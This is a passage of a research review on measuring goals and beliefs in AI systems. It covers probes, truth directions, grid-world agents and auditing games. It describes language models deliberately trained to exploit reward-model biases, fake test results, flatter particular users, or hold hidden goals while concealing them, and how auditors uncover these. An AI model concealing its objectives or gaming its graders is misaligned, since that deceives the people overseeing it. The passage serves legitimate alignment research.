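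Suppose there are three blocks, 6, 8 and 10 centimetres tall. Towers made from random pairs would average 16 centimetres. If the simulated builder's towers average 17.6 and the model's average 16.8, the model's goal-directedness is 0.8 ÷ 1.6 = 0.5. If the model is worse at measuring and the simulated builder also averages only 16.8, the model's goal-directedness for the same towers would be 1, because it has done as well as it can.

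Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in early 2025, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but no better than the others when it also had to plan the tower, which lowered its score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so the score seems to reflect something fairly general about them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring its score up to 1.

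A model might score low because it doesn't realize that more measurements would help, which is a problem with its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues recognize that their method works only if models understand how the parts of a task fit together. The models' written reasoning suggests that they usually understood this. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and carried on without doing so.

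A low score might also mean that a model has other goals, because the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, for example, and either goal would discourage it from measuring a block ten times. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, since a system with bad goals may find it useful to behave well.

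In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main target is a 2024 measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which gives a system a high score for a goal if assuming that it is pursuing that goal predicts its behaviour well. Suppose a mouse is looking for cheese in a maze that has none. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so the measure gives the mouse a score of zero, as it would if the mouse were wandering at random. This seems wrong, because the mouse may well want cheese and falsely believe there is some. A measure based only on what would actually achieve a goal will miss goals that an agent pursues on the basis of false beliefs.

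Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. A mouse that walks away from the cheese in view of the other may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. To work out which, an observer has to consider what each mouse believes about the other, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. Their broadest objection concerns how specific a goal is. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

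They accept that Everitt and colleagues' method could in theory deal with some of the simpler cases, because it takes into account what an agent can do. The objection about specificity remains, but experimenters can often narrow a goal down, as they did with the flavours that the mice worked for. Once someone has specified a goal, a measure of how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve it is about as objective as an exam mark. That measure doesn't show whether the model also has the goal when nobody has put it in a prompt.

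### Representations without stable dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question of whether language models have beliefs and desires into two parts. First they ask whether the models have internal representations at all. They look at five conditions from the philosophical literature and argue that language models meet all of them:

- Their activations carry information about the world.
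- These activations affect what the models write.
- The models can reason with them in familiar ways.
- The relations between them mirror relations in the world, as with colours or directions.
- They come from a process of selection.

On the last condition, training keeps weight changes that reduce errors, much as natural selection keeps useful traits. Unlike mutations, these changes are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that this difference matters to theories based on function.

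The second part is whether the models have stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence inconclusive. On the interpretationist view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, given its beliefs. But a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does, so it is hard to interpret its behaviour as pursuing any one goal. Agents that write software are better candidates, because they can break a large job into steps, test their work and change their plans when something fails. Even so, users set the agents' goals, many agents start each session without any memory, and training may have given them a mix of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires.

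Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem of instability. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. This would explain the variety, but researchers could then infer little about one agent's goals from another's. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different behaviour. That would be more useful for prediction, but almost any helpful answer fits it, so researchers would need cases in which pleasing the user and doing what the user asked lead to different answers.

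A model may behave differently when its prompt changes even if its goals stay the same, because a prompt also changes what the model has reason to believe about its situation. Similarly, someone who wants a mango will go to the fridge or the shop depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. A change in behaviour is evidence against stable goals only when the change in the prompt shouldn't have affected any relevant belief, as when someone merely rewords a question.

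### Goals written down as text

Some AI systems keep their goals in a file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss "language agents", which combine a language model with a written record of what the agent has observed, what it wants and what it plans to do. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One resident's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program passed this goal to the language model along with the agent's important memories, and the model wrote a plan for the day. The agent went round the town, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions in its plans.

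Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents have beliefs and desires according to most theories. If to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes would bring it about, the agent wanted a party. An interpreter who ignored this goal would also struggle to explain what all the agent's conversations had in common. The agent also considers its written goals when deciding which observations to attend to, and guiding attention is another typical feature of desire. If desire requires the capacity to feel pleasure, such agents might not have desires, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that few theories of desire require consciousness.

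This is a strong case that the agent as a whole has a goal, and it is easy to test. If a programmer changed "Valentine's Day party" to "chess tournament" and left the memories alone, the agent would presumably start asking its neighbours about chess. It would then have something like Carlsmith's "goal slot". But the sentence in the file affects behaviour only because the language model acts on it, and the model may have tendencies of its own. If the goal in the file were to poison the guests, a model that developers had trained to avoid harm might refuse. Someone who read only the file could therefore know the agent's intended goal and still mispredict its behaviour.

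### Training a model to have different preferences

Training can change a language model's own choices, whereas changing a goal in a file leaves the model unaltered. Mazeika and colleagues tried to make a small language model choose like a citizens' assembly, a panel of ordinary people picked by lot. They simulated the assembly by giving a larger model profiles of Americans based on census data. Six simulated citizens voted on each question, and the researchers trained the small model on the results of about 10,000 votes. They report that this reduced the small model's political bias and that the change carried over to new scenarios.

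The model might have acquired new preferences, or it might have learned which answers people now expected from it and already tended to give expected answers. In the second case, a prompt that suggested different expectations could undo the change without altering the model's goals.

The training and test questions also drew on the same 373 outcomes, and each was a choice between two options. Good results on such a test don't show what the model would do when carrying out a task. To find out, a developer would have to test it in situations quite different from its training, as the CoinRun researchers did when they moved the coin.

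## Looking for beliefs and goals inside neural networks

Suppose a network steers a robot through a maze, and researchers tell it to "reach the green square". The network has to represent the instruction to act on it, so a good probe can read *green square* from its activations. This doesn't show that the network wants to reach the square, and putting the activations into words wouldn't show it either. The instruction is a fact about the network's task, just as the positions of the walls are facts about the maze, and a network with some other aim could represent both.

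An intervention would give better evidence. If a state represents the network's goal, changing that state should send the robot somewhere else while leaving the network's picture of the maze intact. But a new destination isn't enough by itself. Suppose an edit sends the robot to the red square, and the robot can also answer questions. Its answers would help to show what the edit changed:

| What the edit changed | Where the robot says the green square is | What it says its instructions were |
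|---|---|---|
| Belief about where the green square is | Where the red square really is | Reach the green square |
| Belief about its instructions | The right place | Reach the red square |
| Goal | The right place | Reach the green square |

The second row assumes that the robot wants to follow instructions. Answering questions is also behaviour, so a robot with a reason to hide its new goal might lie. Researchers would therefore want to compare its answers with their probe results.

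### Four conditions for a belief

Researchers have made more progress with beliefs than with goals, because they can collect thousands of sentences whose truth they already know. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling a state inside a language model a belief:

- *Accuracy.* The state should be right about most questions on which the model ought to have true beliefs, such as which country Paris is in.
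- *Coherence.* Confidence that Paris is in France should go with doubt that it isn't, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the reading.
- *Uniformity.* The same method should be able to read the state whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants.
- *Use.* The model should rely on the state when it works out what to write.

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Uniformity mainly helps researchers, who can check a probe only on questions whose answers they already know but want to use it on others, such as why a model recommended one job applicant over another.

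The first two conditions also help to tell beliefs from goals. The content of a goal is usually false while a system is pursuing it. If the goal is to have the boxes on the shelf, for example, they aren't there yet. A state that is nearly always right about geography is therefore unlikely to represent a goal. Desires can also conflict in ways that beliefs shouldn't.

No single condition is enough. On a list of well-known facts, the true sentences are also the ones that are easy to check online and that most Westerners believe, so an accurate probe might be detecting any of these properties. Coherence doesn't rule out the alternatives, because what most people believe about cities is coherent too. The use condition is the hardest to test, since nobody knows in enough detail how a model decides what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help both a model that wants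 to tell the truth and one that wants to deceive, though the two would write different things.

One of the clearest cases of a model using an internal representation involves the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The model learned to produce legal moves, and probes could decode from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Because a powerful probe might have computed the board from a record of the moves, researchers also edited the activations to change the encoded contents of a square. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

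A belief represented inside a model may not be the model's own. A model following a detective story, for example, has to keep track of the detective's false beliefs without sharing them. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) found some components that mainly encoded what was true and others that also encoded what another agent believed.

*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* suggests how a model might do this. Suppose a story says that a cup is red but that Anna thinks it is blue. The paper finds that in three language models, a shared "slot" holds the value, while a separate mechanism selects whether the answer should follow the belief or reality. Moving the slot's contents from one kind of question to the other shifted the answer 87–95% of the way towards the transplanted value, but the selecting mechanism hardly transferred. The slot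 resembles the memory of the digital thermostat, where you can tell which number is the target only from the wiring. The paper is about beliefs and reality, but if models treated facts and goals the same way, a probe that read only the slot could not tell them apart.

### Truth directions

One layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, describes each piece of text with 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the sentence is true. With only two numbers, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, the calculation would be:

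$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1h_1 + w_2h_2)}}$$

If the weights are 2 and −1 and the activations are 1.5 and 0.5, the total is 2.5 and the probability is about 0.92. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers call it a truth direction if true sentences lie further along it than false ones.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect truth well, but the sentences they used never contained the word "not". The probes turned out to be detecting something other than truth. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

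Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that a probe's results depend heavily on the layer where it is trained. They trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" classified such sentences almost perfectly from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 they labelled nearly all negated sentences the wrong way round. A probe would do this if it were detecting whether the city and the country go together. Paris and France go together in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is false. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same simple sentences handled negated ones well, so the model seems to compute something closer to truth in those layers than in the earlier ones.

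Probes are still less reliable on harder sentences. Poulis and colleagues score a probe by how often it ranks a true sentence above a false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, scored 0.82 on new sentences of the same kind. A probe trained on a version with two cities scored only 0.57 on the five-city sentences. Probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three. Even asking the model "Is the following correct?" before each sentence changed the direction, though it also helped probes trained on arithmetic identify true sentences about cities.

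In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth also worked on the other four. One kind was truth within fiction, as in "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". A model can mark that sentence as true without believing that Frodo existed, so a probe's reading of "true" may sometimes mean only "true in the story".

The same probes nearly always failed on two kinds of lying, with scores of about 0.55. In one, the model answered a science question, then changed its answer when a user who claimed expertise preferred another. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement would go against the user's expectations. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that some directions track truth in general while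 others track it only in particular areas, and that a probe trained on one area may miss the general ones.

The model may not use the general directions. When Ying and colleagues pushed the activations along a direction for one area, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Pushing along the general direction made performance slightly worse, so the state that best meets the uniformity condition did badly on use. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions and got more positive results. They found strong accuracy in large models, moderate coherence, consistent directions after training on diverse data, and reliable changes in behaviour when they steered along the probes' directions. Language models seem to have belief-like states about simple facts, but the evidence for a single state that records everything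 a model believes is much weaker.

Probe scores can also mislead if researchers read them on their own. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best anyone could predict from the whole input:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

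Everitt and colleagues measured a model's effort against its ability in a similar way. In one of Garg's experiments, a network estimated an effect by combining the results of several studies. On new data, the probe's score for a quantity that the network needed fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data had become less informative. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 0.78 of the gap between floor and ceiling before and 0.82 after, so the representation was as good as before. Garg also rechecked four influential studies of language models, including work on truth and on Othello. Some of their claims held up, but the input text alone largely explained others.

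### Goals and plans in networks that play games

In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues looked inside one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. They identified 11 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze, that tracked where the cheese was. By changing these numbers, they could steer the agent towards a place they chose. This worked only partly, because the network also tended to head for the top right corner, where the cheese had been in training.

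This comes close to the evidence needed to identify a goal, because the agent went somewhere else and could still find its way round the walls. But the edit may have changed the network's belief about where the cheese was and left its goal of reaching cheese unchanged. The network can't answer questions, and it has no obvious use for the cheese's location except to go there, so the two descriptions predict the same moves. They would predict different moves for an agent that sometimes had a reason to avoid cheese. When it had such a reason, the same edit would make it keep away from the chosen place if the channels held a belief, and go there if they held a goal.

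In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found representations of plans in a neural network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, which way the network would later move or push a box there. Editing the representations of these plans changed what the network did, which is good evidence that it used them to choose its moves. A plan is a conative representation, since it specifies moves for the network to make. It is also instrumental, and the same plan could serve the goal of solving the puzzle or, if the marked squares were next to walls, the goal of getting boxes next to walls.

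### A language model in a grid world

GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published, receives instructions, unlike networks trained on a single game. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal and colleagues, studies the model's behaviour and activations together. The model sees a map whose text symbols mark walls, open squares, its own position and a goal square. The prompt tells it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it chooses one move at a time.

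The model's moves got worse as the grids became larger and more crowded with walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every trial.

The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, one with a key on it. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% compared with 75.5%).

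Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. That could have given it a liking for keys, a habit of going to them or a false belief that this key would be useful. The prompt explained how keys and doors work even when the grid had no door, which makes the false belief more plausible.

To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a probe on its activations from just before it began writing its reasoning. Given a square's coordinates, the probe had to classify the square as a wall, open, the goal, the agent or outside the grid. It was right about 70% of the time, and linear probes did much worse. The resulting map usually included the true positions of the agent and the goal, but it also marked several neighbouring squares and showed walls poorly. Even on the largest grids, 15 squares by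 15, the probe's top predicted positions for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps off.

Garg's question about the floor applies to the 70% figure. The example grids in the prompts have walls all round the edge, so a probe that decoded only the grid's size from the model could label the edge squares correctly. Those squares make up 40 of the 121 in an 11-by-11 grid. But the grid's size wouldn't help the probe find the goal, so its success there is better evidence that the model represented the layout.

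Next, the researchers asked whether the model's moves made sense given the decoded map:

| Averages across grid sizes | |
|---|---|
| Moves that were best on the real grid | 86.9% |
| Moves that were best on the decoded map | 82.5% |
| Wrong moves on the real grid that were right by the decoded map | 57.9% |

More than half of the model's mistakes would have been good moves if the decoded map had been correct, so they may reflect false beliefs about the grid rather than a lack of interest in the goal. An observer who judged the model only against the real grid would have missed this. But the real grid predicted the moves better than the decoded map did, so the map probably leaves out some of what the model knows. Some wrong moves would also fit an inaccurate map by chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good in an open grid.

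The researchers got a better match when they considered up to ten likely positions for the agent and the goal. They take this as a sign that the model was acting on an uncertain map. They may be right, but allowing more positions also gives each move more chances to count as correct.

Other probes tested whether the activations encoded the model's plans. The best one correctly predicted the next move 66% of the time from activations recorded after the model's reasoning, compared with 42% from those recorded before it and 25% for random guesses. Before the reasoning, it got the next five moves all correct 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. The model seems to have shifted from representing its surroundings to representing what it was about to do.

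Probes can't show whether the model uses the information they detect, so Arghal and colleagues also swapped activations between pairs of 7-by-7 grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. Swapping one layer at a time didn't change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. Swapping all the layers together did change it, at least at the symbols for the grid and just before the model's answer. But replacing every layer's activations for the whole grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so the result is weak evidence about where the model stores the information. The swaps also changed where the goal square was, not whether the model wanted to reach it. To test the goal itself, researchers could keep the grid the same and try to change which square the model heads for.

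### Whether language models have intentions

Function vectors come closer to passing such a test. If a prompt gives a language model a few examples such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", the model will give the opposite of the next word. Researchers can average the output of each component that matters most for this task, then sum the averages to get a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations on another prompt can make the model produce opposites. The vector changes what the model does with a word, while the model still relies on the information it already has about the word's meaning.

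The philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether such states are intentions. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe his assessment, which also covers "output features", internal states that directly make particular words more likely. Williams looks for five typical features of intentions:

| Feature | Williams's finding |
|---|---|
| Their function is to make the world match their content | Plausibly present |
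| They can concern later outcomes | Present over at least ten pieces of text |
| Several different actions can satisfy them | Present |
| They are stable and settle what to do | Partly present at best |
| They fit together with other intentions in a plan | Partly present at best |

A model writing a rhyming couplet illustrates the difficulty with commitment. It may choose "hat" as the final word in advance, yet "cat" can keep influencing the line leading up to it. Williams thinks this suggests that if the model has intentions, they differ from ours. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a fallback in mind and choose a first plan that leaves it open. Someone who intends to take the train might pick a hotel that is also near the bus station. To tell whether the influence of "cat" reflects a lack of commitment or a sensible fallback, we would have to see what the model did when "hat"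 stopped working.

Newer evidence also makes the finding about abstraction less secure. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and found them nearly at right angles. A single abstract intention to give opposites should produce similar vectors in both formats. The researchers also found other vectors that were more stable across formats, so the model may represent the concept abstractly even though the function vectors don't.

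Function vectors last only as long as the prompt that produces them, and the examples in that prompt set the task, so they are good candidates for short-lived instrumental goals. Unlike a final goal, they don't explain why the model does what its prompt asks.

### Can these methods rule out other attitudes?

Friedman and Duede object more generally to looking for attitudes inside networks, as Chalmers's programme proposes. They argue that a state could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions without being a belief, because it might be what Michael Bratman calls an acceptance. An engineer designing a bridge may accept that every lorry on it will be fully loaded without believing it, and if asked to bet on the weight of the next lorry, would bet on something lighter. Like beliefs, acceptances guide action, have to be fairly coherent and can concern any subject. But they change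 with the practical stakes, whereas beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts.

A probe trained on labelled true and false sentences can't draw this distinction, because the stakes never vary in its training data. The choice of labels also matters. In the Othello work, results differed greatly depending on whether researchers classified the board by black and white or by whose turn it was. Friedman and Duede think that even perfect access to a model's activations might not be enough to identify desires, because several typical features of desire concern what a system does when its options change. They recommend studying behaviour first, while varying the model's training, prompts, tools and earlier conversation. One study they cite asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then let them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models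 had read or debated more about such topics, both their stated views and choices shifted.

Defenders of probes can accept much of this and still use them. Researchers could give a model the same evidence about the lorries in two prompts, one about designing a bridge and one about placing a bet, and probe the same internal state in both. A reading that changed with the stakes would suggest acceptance, and one that followed only the evidence would suggest belief. Friedman and Duede are right that designing suitable data for this would be a research task in itself, but that is a reason to collect better data rather than abandon probes.

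Behaviour can also fail to show what a system wants. No set of chess games can distinguish Wanda, who wants to win, from Lou, who wants to lose but plans so badly that he plays the same moves. An engineer who could examine how each chose a move might find that only Lou represented losing as the aim. Friedman and Duede also acknowledge that their conclusions would hold only for the kinds of situation researchers had tested.

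They don't reject work on activations, and one of their examples shows how the two approaches can help each other. Biologists studying weakly electric fish had long used electrical signals that covered the whole animal. Then they watched the fish hunt and realized that prey produced much narrower signals. When they tried those, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

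Researchers could study the useless key in the grid world the same way. They could tell GPT-OSS-20B that the grid has no door, then use a probe to check whether it still represents one. If it does, a false belief may explain the detour. If it doesn't and the model still goes for the key, they could put the key behind a wall, so that the model has to move away from the key before it can reach it. A model that wanted the key would go around the wall, while one that only had a habit of stepping towards keys would probably fail to reach it.

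## Auditing models that were given hidden goals

If GPT-OSS-20B went around a wall to reach the useless key, researchers would have reason to think it wanted the key, but they would have no record of its goals to check this against. In an auditing game, researchers train a goal or tendency into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is investigate the model and report what they find. The researchers can then score the report because they know what they trained in. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presents these games as a way to learn what an audit of a real model might miss.

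### A model that exploits its graders

Samuel Marks and colleagues set up an influential game of this kind in 2025. Their target exploits reward models, networks that predict which answers people will prefer. Developers use a reward model's scores to train language models. The scores are sometimes wrong, so a language model can learn to score well with answers that people don't want.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the target, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, got its hidden goal:

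1. It trained on text that included documents about an invented Oxford study. According to the documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases when answering users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

The documents supplied beliefs about reward models, and the later training was supposed to supply the goal of scoring well with them. The five biases left out of that training can be used to check whether it did. A model that wants high scores and believes the documents should show these five too, whereas a model that learned only 47 separate habits would have no reason to. The first model would be combining things it had learned separately, as a rat does in a devaluation test.

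Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that four human teams investigated the model and three found its hidden objective. One way to find it was with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics. Marks and colleagues could also get around the model's training in secrecy by making it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or continue a plain text with no chat format.

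Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that when auditors succeeded at this game in earlier experiments by using tools for examining activations, they did so by tracing the odd behaviour back to the training data. An auditor who finds the fake Oxford study knows what the model has read, but still has to work out from its behaviour what it wants.

People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that could play it repeatedly. A single agent won only 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had also used the game to develop the agents.

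### Fifty-six models that keep a secret

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of targets for AuditBench. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play an invented assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, like flattery, appear in most conversations, while others, like a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only when the right topic comes up.

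The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Before any concealment training, the document-trained models confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models in response to about 9%, according to a summary of the work by Sheshadri and colleagues. The researchers then trained the models to conceal the behaviour, either by having them imitate evasive answers or with a stronger method that also penalized confessions. The stronger method reduced both rates to about 2% or less. The researchers produced 56 models in total, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training.

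The auditor was an AI agent that could chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tools had the target continue a plain text, write a user's message, or finish a reply that the auditor had started, instead of writing an ordinary reply. These tools made almost no difference when the auditor had to think up the inputs itself, but when a helper model generated many varied inputs, the success rate rose to between 52% and 58%.

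One target, for example, gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this through chat alone. But when the target had to write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then tested how the target treated them. With this tool, the auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

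Tools for examining activations helped less. They raised average success from 40% to 47% on document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training. Conversation-trained models with the stronger secrecy training were the hardest targets, and no tool raised success on them by more than about two percentage points.

Some tools produced good evidence when researchers tested them alone but didn't help the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest three reasons:

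- *The auditor underused the tool.* In two-thirds of the investigations where it could have had the target continue a plain text, it never did.
- *The tool distracted it.* One tool altered the target's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The auditor followed these false leads, and its overall success fell to 22%.
- *The auditor misread the evidence.* One target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features about the inputs and outputs of programming problems, but the auditor only asked general questions about puzzles and code.

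In the last case, the tool had found the right topic, but the auditor still had to work out which of many possible behaviors the model showed when that topic came up.

### Putting activations into words

A tool that produces sentences might close some of this gap. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about the other model's instructions, such as whether it had to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. They also trained the oracle to predict the words just before or after those that produced the activations.

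The researchers then tested the oracle on models with planted secrets, although its training had included no such models. One group of target models played Taboo, giving hints about a word such as "moon" without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of examining activations. The target's knowledge of the word is a belief. Giving hints without saying it is closer to a goal, and an oracle can sometimes describe that too.

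Six other targets had learned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. Auditors with an oracle averaged 2 out of 5 on these, the mark for finding the subject of the training, such as risky investments. A higher mark required noticing that something was wrong with the model, which may not have been possible because most of these targets behaved well on other subjects. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly and tends to answer even when it has little information.

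Natural language autoencoders need no questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the target model together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The better the rebuilt activation, the higher the score:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt activations}}{\text{average squared error from always guessing the mean activation}}$$

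If always guessing the mean gives an error of 1 and the autoencoder's error is 0.3, its score is 0.7. The paper's autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't reward a text for being true. The two copies could have developed a private code, but paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, so they probably hadn't. False details are a bigger problem. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme and claims that recurred from one word to the next were more often right.

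The same method can alter a model's beliefs. In one test, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers took the autoencoder's text for one activation and changed "reward" to "penalty". They turned the original and edited texts back into activations and added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

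Like giving a rat free pellets, this changes a belief about what an action earns without changing how much the reward is worth. The result suggests that the model chose even numbers for the sake of the reward, though the idea of a penalty might also have made it more careful to do as the user asked. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

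Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an autoencoder on the model that exploits its graders. Anthropic reports that AI auditors with this tool won 12% to 15% of the time without seeing any training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors without the tool. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the autoencoder's description of this included the phrase "known reward model biases". The autoencoder started as a copy of the target, so it contained some information about the fake study from the start. Descriptions from another autoencoder, trained on a later layer, often mentioned particular biases but never reward models.

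To win, an auditor had to show that the model *knew* its odd behaviours were exploiting errors in reward models. This knowledge is a belief and does not establish a goal, because a model could know that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and habitually add chocolate, without doing so in order to score well.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got almost the opposite result with a replica of the same model. An introspection adapter is a small add-on that makes a model describe its own behaviour. The researchers trained theirs on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, and auditors using it succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench. With the adapter, the replica reported 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without it, but it never said that it was trying to get high scores, the goal that was supposed to explain those biases.

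The replica showed one of those 16 biases without being directly trained to, which is only weak evidence that it was pursuing high scores. A model with that goal would be expected to show the bias, but the AuditBench results show that training a model on text about a behaviour can be enough to produce it.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Auditors who have a copy of the model from before the goal was planted can look for what changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through both versions of a model. They averaged the difference in activations over the first few words and turned it into a list of related words. They also added the difference to the trained model's activations to exaggerate the change. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training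 only on sequences of numbers. Its word list included "cat" and "kitty", and when the researchers asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model with the added difference produced one about a "cozy cat coffee".

The method worked on most of the 33 models tested. An AI auditor given its results identified at least the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, but gave a detailed account, scoring at least 4 out of 5, for only 30%. The best auditor that could only chat with the models identified at least the general subject for 39%.

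The difference between those two marks matters for telling beliefs from goals. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes, such as that they should be baked at 450 degrees. Its word list was about cooking, but a model that wanted people to bake more cakes might have produced a similar list.

The traces may be clear because the training was narrow. If every training document is about cakes, a network can do better in training by keeping the topic active all the time, and the topic then stays active even when the network reads about something else. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text removed most of the trace, and the ordinary training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

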